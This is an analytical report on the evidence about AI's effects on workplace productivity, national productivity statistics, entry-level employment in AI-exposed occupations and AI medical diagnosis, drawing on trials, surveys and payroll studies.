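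Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran a randomised trial in which 453 university-educated professionals did writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and brief reports, and half were allowed to use ChatGPT. That half took 40 per cent less time, and graders who did not know who had used it rated their work 18 per cent higher. The tasks were short and self-contained, with no colleagues to consult or old documents to match, so they suited a chatbot better than most office work does.

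Programming has had the most trials. The first two results below come from *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) and the other three from METR (2026).

| Trial | Who took part | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| One set exercise | Developers building a small web server | Finished 55.8 per cent faster |
| Three field experiments | 4,867 developers at their own companies | Completed 26 per cent more tasks |
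| METR, February to June 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | Took 19 per cent longer (range 2 to 39 per cent longer) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Took 18 per cent less time (range 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 newly recruited developers | Took 4 per cent less time (range 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more) |

The range is the span of effects that the data could plausibly support.

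The size of the gain depends heavily on the developer and the task. In the three field experiments, it went mostly to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no gain, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). In METR's first trial, volunteers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, in large projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They were slower with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

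That slowdown, which critics of the industry still quote, was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR's second trial suggests a gain, though both groups' ranges include a small loss. METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low because developers were reluctant to work without AI, a problem that will affect other experiments too. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also put people off. Some developers worked with several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

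### What executives see in their own firms

For whole companies, the best source is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, carried out between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They were not paid, and in three of the countries the central bank ran the survey, which helps to keep out people posing as executives. The survey defines productivity as sales per employee, adjusted for prices.

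| | United States | Britain | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on employment in the past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| Expected change in productivity over the next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

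The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that AI has raised productivity by an average of 0.29 per cent so far. Executives expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, mostly through less hiring. American employees expected a productivity gain of 0.9 per cent, less than half the American executives' figure.

Press reports differ on the share of firms that saw no effect from AI partly because the paper by Yotzov and colleagues changed. An earlier abstract gave the share as over 80 per cent, and the revision of March 2026 gave it as nine in ten. In the paper, 31 per cent of firms did not use AI at all, although the headline of Tangermann (2026), *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, suggests that nine in ten tried it and were disappointed. If every firm that reported an effect on productivity was a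 user, about one user in six had noticed a change.

The average is also rough. Executives chose among five answers, and the researchers counted any gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent. If two firms in every hundred had raised productivity by 30 per cent, they would have added 0.6 percentage points to the true average but only 0.15 to the survey's. The survey could therefore miss very large gains at a small number of firms. It also relies on executives' opinions, and they may not know what their firms' sales would have been without AI. However, the same panels of executives have forecast their firms' sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately.

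These firms include builders, shops and restaurants, so they are weak evidence about Google or Amazon. They are relevant because the AI companies promise that their customers will become far more productive. The American executives, the most optimistic of the four groups, expected productivity to rise by an extra three-quarters of a per cent a year.

### Agents that arrived after the survey

The NBER survey may already be out of date. It covered roughly 2023 to 2025, when most workers had only chatbots and tools that completed lines of code. Agents that could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day arrived during 2026. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing a sudden change in what they could do.

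Use was also rising quickly before then. In Britain, where the researchers had asked the same questions early in 2025, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, and the share of executives who never used it at work fell from 45 to 25 per cent. Businesses have since paid far more for AI, as Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth shows, and it would be odd for so many customers to keep paying more if it did nothing for them.

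The most detailed evidence on the new agents at work comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed engineers there from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Both agents carry out programming work on instructions typed into a command line.

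The researchers first estimated how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the agents. They measured how closely, over the previous 461 days, the adopters' output had moved with that of engineers who never used either tool, and projected that relationship forward. The adopters merged 24 per cent more pull requests than projected, with a plausible range of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have if the method was sound.

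Compared with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15 per cent more changes in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50 per cent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of this difference may arise because engineers with plenty of easy changes to make have more reason to use an agent. An earlier study of the coding tool Cursor found gains that vanished by the third month, but the gain at Microsoft was still 20 per cent in March and April.

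All these engineers could already use older AI tools, so the 24 per cent gain comes on top of any gain from those. This is a large effect, and it supports executives who say that AI has changed programming. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and the keenest may have been about to speed up anyway. The researchers acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. They also work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, and they found that it raised output about twice as much as Anthropic's rival product.

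Labour productivity leaves out what a company spends on computing. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and the extra pull requests are as valuable as the others, an agent that increases the engineer's pull requests by 24 per cent is worth at most $72,000 a year. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite the case of a Meta employee whose AI use in one month could have cost more than $1.4 million.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for the same change at OpenAI, in the public code of its programming agent, Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. No person could do that unaided, so if the estimates are sound, the gain on those days was very large. But the people who build Codex probably use it better than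 anyone else, and some of the changes may not have been worth the time they would have taken without AI.

Given these studies, the survey's 0.29 per cent is a poor guide to software teams in late 2026. The studies provide little evidence about other work, because lawyers and marketing managers can't check their work the way a programmer can test code by running it. The NBER researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year, so later rounds will cover firms that have used agents for months.

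### Where the gains go

Programmers can work much faster with AI while their company's financial results barely change, and the most obvious reason is the time spent checking their work. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* reports that by May 2026 individuals were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs and failures had all grown several times faster than output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's order to double output, is named for the same problem. The extra reviewing matters less for teams that did little of it before, since a team that spent an hour a week on reviews can manage three.

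Faster coding also leaves the rest of the job as slow as before. Writing code takes up 25 to 35 per cent of the work of making software, according to Dubach (2026). The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. Amdahl's law, which Amodei used for his forecast of tenfold productivity, shows how much this limits the gain. If a task takes up a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, then

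output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Doubling the speed of coding raises output by 14 to 21 per cent. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output would rise by only 33 to 54 per cent, as long as everything else took the same time. Agents that can also test and plan would raise that limit.

Companies get the larger gains only after they reorganise the work, and that takes time. A bank that uses AI to write loan reports in an hour won't lend any faster if its credit committee still meets once a month. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued in Fortune that any technology needs changes in organisation, other investments and better-trained workers before productivity rises.

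Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, says in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that most American firms have not used AI on any scale. Some have become less productive for now, he says, because they hired people to work out how to use it and have no results yet. Perhaps 10 per cent have worked it out and gained a lot. Furman expects the struggling firms to recover. Economists call this kind of dip and recovery a J-curve. If he is right, today's average is a poor guide to later years.

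Workers may keep part of the gain. American employees in the NBER survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If that work would have taken twice as long without it, they saved 1.8 hours, or 4.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Someone on a salary may spend the time polishing a report or going home earlier, and has little reason to tell a manager who is looking for jobs to cut. If workers kept half the time, their employer would get about 2 per cent more work. Mark Ma's finding that productivity is lower where employees feel worse about AI is consistent with workers keeping some of the gain.

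A company whose sales rise or fall by 5 per cent in an ordinary year can't tell from its accounts whether AI added 2 per cent. Extra work also has to reach customers before it counts as sales, so a feature that engineers finish in March may not bring in money until the following year. If staff use the time AI saves to answer customers more politely, the improvement may never appear in sales per employee.

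### The dispute over the national figures

American labour productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent between July and September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest pace since the third quarter of 2020. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2 per cent, which would compound to 4.9 per cent if it continued for a year. Manufacturing productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5 per cent. Quarterly figures can change a lot as better data arrive. The bureau's first estimate, in November, was 3.6 per cent, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Year-on-year comparisons are steadier, and by that measure productivity rose 2.4 per cent.

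The country's productivity growth averaged 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has averaged 2.4 per cent since 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from AI.

To answer that, they split labour productivity into two parts. Workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, and they also produce more when firms combine the same people and equipment in a better way. Economists call the second part total factor productivity (TFP):

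growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

If capital earns a third of all income and equipment per hour of work grows by 3 per cent, that adds 1 per cent to output per hour without any improvement in TFP.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI had nothing to do with the improvement in US productivity. Huxiu covered his study for Chinese readers in *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) ("US productivity growth is not driven by AI, and budget decisions may carry trillion-dollar debt risks"). During the pandemic, many companies kept staff they did not need at the time, a practice known as labour hoarding. Afterwards they could expand without hiring, so output per hour rose even though workers had not learned to work better.

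Luck offers three pieces of evidence. First, slower growth in hours worked can account for the whole improvement in productivity, and investment in equipment also grew more slowly, when an AI boom should have made it grow faster. Second, labour productivity rose 2.5 per cent in the year to March 2026, but total factor productivity rose only 0.07 per cent after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted it for how hard firms were working their people and machines. Third, industries that had hoarded labour improved more, while none of six measures of exposure to AI explained any of the differences between industries.

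The last comparison is the weakest part of the case against AI, because a measure of an industry's exposure to AI doesn't show how well its firms use the tools. But other economists reach similar conclusions using other methods. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the improvement mostly predates generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects later. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that he found no "AI miracle" in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and that TFP had fallen in 2026.

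Furman gives AI a little more credit and thinks it may have added about half a percentage point in total to output per hour since 2019. He measures growth in output per hour at 2.1 per cent a year, or over 14 per cent for the whole period, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth. He expects growth to settle near 2.5 per cent a year, well below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

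The forecasts for the next decade differ even more widely. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American TFP by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, while Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs wrote in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year. Acemoglu uses a simple formula:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

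Acemoglu estimates that AI will improve 4.6 per cent of tasks, which implies a saving of about 14 per cent on each. He made the estimate in 2024, before agents could complete a day's programming, so 4.6 per cent now looks low. If AI improved 20 per cent of tasks by the same 14 per cent, productivity would rise by 2.8 per cent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other assumptions and reached a very different result.

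The answer matters for the US federal budget. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget forecasts, included a gain from AI in its main projection for the first time. Luck estimates that each tenth of a percentage point in yearly productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

All these judgements date from July 2026 or earlier, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter isn't enough to settle the matter. Even a large gain in programming would be hard to find in national figures. If software developers earned 2 per cent of all pay and became 25 per cent more productive, national output per hour would rise by about 0.5 per cent, spread over several years. Some of that gain would not appear at all, because American statisticians value the software a company writes for its own use largely by what it costs to make.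 If Google's engineers wrote twice as much of this software for the same salaries, the national accounts would record little change until the software improved something that Google sells.

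## What has happened to jobs

About nine in ten American firms said in the NBER survey that AI had not changed their employment, so any effect on national totals should still be small. But American executives expected AI to cut their headcount by 1.2 per cent over the following three years, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). Researchers have found no sign of mass job losses, but several have found that employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI is most capable.

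### The national figures

American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent, its lowest since January 2025.

The unemployment rate can fall while jobs disappear because it covers only people who have a job or are looking for one. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that this group, the labour force, shrank by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. The labour force numbers about 170 million, so if all 178,000 had been looking for work, their departure alone would explain the month's fall of 0.1 percentage points.

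Economists disagree about whether this is good news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or near full employment and that "most people who want to work already have jobs". But hourly pay rose by only 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers short of workers would normally pay more. Brown notes that the economy may need far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low now that fewer immigrants are arriving. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation are making employers cautious.

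These figures rule out mass displacement so far. Even the bottom of Amodei's range, 10 per cent unemployment, would mean about 10 million more people out of work than today. But the figures can't show a smaller effect or its cause. The payroll survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so a loss of 6,000 is statistically no different from a modest gain. The largest losses in November were in leisure and hospitality, which shed 31,000 jobs, and chatbots can't do much of the work in that sector, such as cleaning hotel rooms. A software engineer who loses her job and takes a worse-paid one in a shop still counts as employed, and a graduate who gives up looking and returns to university does not count as unemployed.

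### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab looks beneath the totals. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should be shrinking as a share of the workforce, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains. The lab measures the change with a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|

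If 2 workers in every 100 move from programming to nursing and nothing else changes, programming's share of workers falls by 2 percentage points and nursing's rises by 2. The index is half the sum of these changes, or 2 per cent, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The lab compares the rise in the index since November 2022 with its rise after earlier technologies, such as the internet, reached offices.

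Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the lab's researchers found the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and had begun before AI was common at work. They also found no sign that people from AI-exposed occupations made up a growing share of the unemployed, as NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported. Early in 2026, Briefly, summarising a *Fortune* article, reported that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed any longer than before. That is a useful check, because people whose occupation is disappearing should take longer to find work.

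The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The same result a year later, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, is strong evidence against an economy-wide upheaval. But an index of occupations for the whole workforce does not account for age. If a firm stops recruiting junior programmers and hires experienced ones instead, the share of programmers stays the same, so the index does not change.

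### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers can use payroll records to separate workers by age. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, and two Stanford colleagues have studied records from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of this work, follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, which here means an estimate of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

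Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had kept pace, there would have been 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start. There were 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

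By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. The better-known figure of 16 per cent, from an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), isn't directly comparable because it was adjusted for shocks to each firm.

The gap in young people's employment between highly exposed and barely exposed jobs comes from hiring, not dismissals. Departures have become rarer since 2022 in every age group, and among young people they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones. Employers did not cut starting pay either, though the data cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

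Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Youth employment fell more in occupations where users more often handed tasks over. In occupations where users mostly asked for help, youth employment showed no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher. This is the study's best evidence that AI is at least part of the cause, because there is no obvious reason for the effects of interest rates or remote work to vary with how people use a chatbot.

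Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared, and the researchers have tested most of the rival explanations. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, after adjusting for each of these explanations in turn. It covers only firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap, percentage points | Plausible range |
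|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| How often its job adverts offer remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of its workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the link between AI and jobs, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Remote work explains a little of it. It is a serious alternative explanation because new recruits may learn less from colleagues they never meet, which makes them less worth hiring. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, found that remote work explained much more of the link.

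Adjusting for education halves the gap, and two possible explanations are hard to separate. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, so that employers want fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

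Over-hiring is the explanation that fits Big Tech best. The study's results hardly change when it leaves out technology firms or computing occupations, but exposed occupations in general also boomed during the pandemic. Youth employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had cancelled out the boom by about the time ChatGPT appeared. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years and left relative youth employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level.

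The sceptics have a better argument based on timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job adverts fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt these occupations early, since many of them recruit people straight from university. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

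The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to young people in white-collar firms but probably too high for the country as a whole.

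Other research on young people mostly points the same way. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, and finds a relative decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs, although the number in those jobs hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates from the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

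Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. They used the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026 to compare recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The finding held in all three comparisons, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They did find some link between unemployment and remote work.

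Fairlie and Wu's results are compatible with the Census Bureau's. A computer science graduate who ends up managing a café has lost earnings but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also average over all graduates, so their results could miss losses among programmers, who are outnumbered by nurses and teachers.

### Firms that buy AI

Most of these studies measure what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) instead measures how much firms spend on AI. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and bill-paying software, so they could see which customers paid AI suppliers, when and how much. Simon works for Revelio Labs, which estimates each firm's staff from online career profiles. Together the records cover 21,559 American firms up to February 2026.

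A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy spenders were the top third of adopters, ranked by spending per employee in those first three months.

| | No sustained spending | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
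| Typical staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Effect on staff over the next two years | – | No clear change | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level staff | – | No clear change | +12.0% |

The effects in the last two rows come from comparing each adopter with firms that had not yet started spending on AI but would later spend at a similar rate. This is much fairer than comparing adopters with firms that never bought AI, which were already growing more slowly. Heavy spenders added staff in engineering, sales and customer service, all areas that AI is supposed to threaten.

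The obvious objection is that growing firms buy more AI. A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to coding tools and start recruiting in the same month. Of the adopters, 34 per cent had venture capital behind them, compared with about 10 per cent of the firms that never adopted. Comparing early heavy spenders with later ones accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for a funding round that leads to both purchases and hiring. In 3 of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked, heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed detectably from those of the comparison firms.

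The gap in staff was 2 per cent after three months and about 32 per cent after eighteen. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that it widened because firms gradually learn to use the technology. But the gap would also widen if one group of firms was growing faster for reasons other than AI.

The result also covers few workers. The 1,664 heavy spenders averaged 27 staff and employed about 44,000 people in total, so a 10.2 per cent increase comes to about 4,500 jobs. The light spenders employed about 770,000 and showed no clear change. The gain was statistically clear in only one sector, information, which includes software and media. The "heavy" spenders also bought very little AI by the standards of late 2026, since $33.67 a month is roughly the price of one business chatbot subscription per employee.

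Kharazian told Fortune that Big Tech had "definitely overhired" in the pandemic and that some companies were blaming AI for the resulting layoffs, while firms that used AI and had not overhired kept growing. The study does show that buying AI need not lead to job cuts. But a software start-up with 27 people is a poor model for Amazon or Meta, because it has almost no routine office work to eliminate and far more room to grow.

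### Call centres and building sites

The evidence is mixed on customer service, where many people expected AI to replace workers first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the occupations where employment of young workers has fallen substantially. But firms in Ramp's data that spent heavily on AI had about 6 per cent more customer-service staff than the comparison firms, and light spenders showed no clear change.

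These results concern different employers. A start-up with more customers needs more people to answer their questions, while a large company can give the simple questions to a chatbot and hire fewer beginners.

AI may also move call-centre work abroad instead of ending it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better translation makes it easier to trade labour across borders. Earlier research found that automatically translating eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent. Others argue that the technology's weaknesses will keep call centres in business. If Harrington is right, offshore call centres could grow while some American agents lose their jobs.

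Goldman Sachs economists Dong and Briggs judge that AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. They also estimate that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

The figures for construction jobs (319,000) and layoffs (208,000) measure different things, so the larger number of construction jobs does not mean that AI has created work overall. The first figure is the number of extra jobs at one moment, and it depends on how the economists drew the trend. The second is the total number of dismissals over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found other jobs. Most of the builders will need new projects once the data centres are finished, and a laid-off copywriter cannot easily become an electrician.

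### How the findings can all be right

A hiring slowdown reduces the number of young workers first because people soon age out of the group and have to be replaced. In a department with 100 people aged 22 to 25, spread evenly by age, about 25 turn 26 every year. Even if nobody resigns, the department has to recruit 25 more to keep the group at 100. If it recruits only 20, the group shrinks by 5 per cent in a year without any dismissals. A group of people in their forties loses members far more slowly, so a hiring slowdown takes much longer to show.

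Layoffs may follow, and California unemployment claims are a tentative sign that they have begun for some people. A California Policy Lab study found no statewide jump in claims from AI-exposed roles since late 2022, Fortune reported. But claims were elevated among college-educated workers in highly exposed roles, and claims from exposed roles had risen significantly around San Francisco. That region has many AI users and also many technology firms that over-hired, so either could explain the rise there.

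Job losses among young workers barely show in national totals. In the ADP records, people aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of all employees, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11 per cent fall in employment among the young workers in those occupations removes at most about 0.6 per cent of total employment (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.11) over three and a half years. Total employment in the same records grew by about 6 per cent. The Yale study could therefore find no disruption in the same labour market where the Stanford study found a serious problem for one group.

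Firms that adopt AI can also add jobs while other firms lose them. Suppose two firms in the same market each employ 100 people and sell 10,000 units. One adopts AI, which raises its output per worker by 25 per cent, then cuts its price and sells 13,750 units with 110 people. If the lower price raises total sales only to 21,250 units, the other firm sells 7,500 and needs 75 people. The adopter employs 10 per cent more people, but the two firms together employ 15 fewer. A study that compared the two firms would estimate that AI raised employment by more than 10 per cent, because the rival's losses widen the gap.

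Nobody has shown that the firms in Ramp's data took work from rivals on this scale. If demand had risen more, the market would have gained jobs, as in the high-elasticity calculations in the first section. But a comparison between firms can't distinguish the two cases, and national figures are too coarse to do so for a single industry.

The Stanford and Ramp samples also contain different employers. ADP's firms tend to be large, and the main results include only those that existed throughout the period, whereas Ramp's heavy spenders are small and young. Some of the graduates whom large firms stopped hiring may have gone to start-ups. But the 12 per cent increase in entry-level staff at Ramp's heavy spenders amounts to about 2,000 people, on Ramp's figures, so many start-ups outside this sample would also have to be growing to make much difference.

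### Whose forecast fits best

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that half of all entry-level office jobs would be lost within five years. He was right about where the losses would start, and the shortfall in ADP's records has widened since. His forecast looks much too pessimistic about the pace so far. The shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030. Actual losses would be smaller, because the shortfall also counts growth that never happened. The shortfall may grow faster if AI agents spread through offices as quickly as they have through software teams, and the records end just as the spread through offices was beginning.

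Altman's original worry about entry-level office jobs fits the evidence better than his later relief at having been wrong. Unemployment figures for the whole economy are reassuring, but entry-level work in occupations exposed to AI is the one area where several studies find job losses.

The best evidence for the promise of more jobs comes from Ramp's heavy spenders. They roughly match the companies Zuckerberg described in his letter, which are small, use AI intensively and hire more people, including engineers and beginners. He also claimed that enough such companies would appear to make up for the jobs lost at big ones. No study here tests that claim, and the few thousand jobs in Ramp's sample could not offset even Meta's cuts. Pichai's narrower claim, that AI would make engineers worth hiring, fits the 7 per cent rise in engineering staff at the heavy spenders, though it fits experienced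 engineers better than new graduates.

Huang's forecast that AI would leave the number of jobs about the same is the closest to current totals. It is also the easiest to meet, because the total can stay steady while some graduates cannot find a first job and some builders have more work than they can finish.

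## Promises about health, education and shared wealth

Someone who loses a job to AI may still benefit from it as a patient, parent or shopper. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg all appeal to such benefits in their essays, and Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* states Microsoft's hope to "help millions of people when it matters most".

### Diagnosing patients who do not exist

Microsoft published its best medical evidence in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model simulate a panel of specialists. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), an "orchestrator" decides what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, and revises its possible diagnoses as results come in. Most medical AI receives the whole file at once, so it doesn't have to decide what to find out next, which is a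 hard part of a doctor's work.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system named the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. This smaller gap matters more to most people, who will never have an illness unusual enough to appear in a medical journal.

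Microsoft has made the comparison fairer since its first attempt. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) claimed accuracy of up to 85 per cent, more than four times the physicians' rate, but those physicians could not look anything up. Letting physicians look things up in the new study cut the system's lead from 3.8 times to 2.3 times.

The physicians, however, were generalists, and Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* ("Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in complex cases") that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. He adds that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that the best scores came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hospitals might therefore get much of the benefit from any good model, even without Microsoft's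 orchestrator.

No patients took part, so the study can't show whether the system works when people describe their symptoms badly, or whether its diagnoses lead to better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. The company has not given a start date.

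In 2025 OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. But patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they felt better.

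There is better evidence that AI has helped patients in breast screening, though the software is specialised and none of the six companies sells it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. No more cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group than in the other group, so the radiologists did not save time by missing dangerous tumours. A hospital could use that time to shorten its waiting list or to employ fewer radiologists.

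### A drug under test

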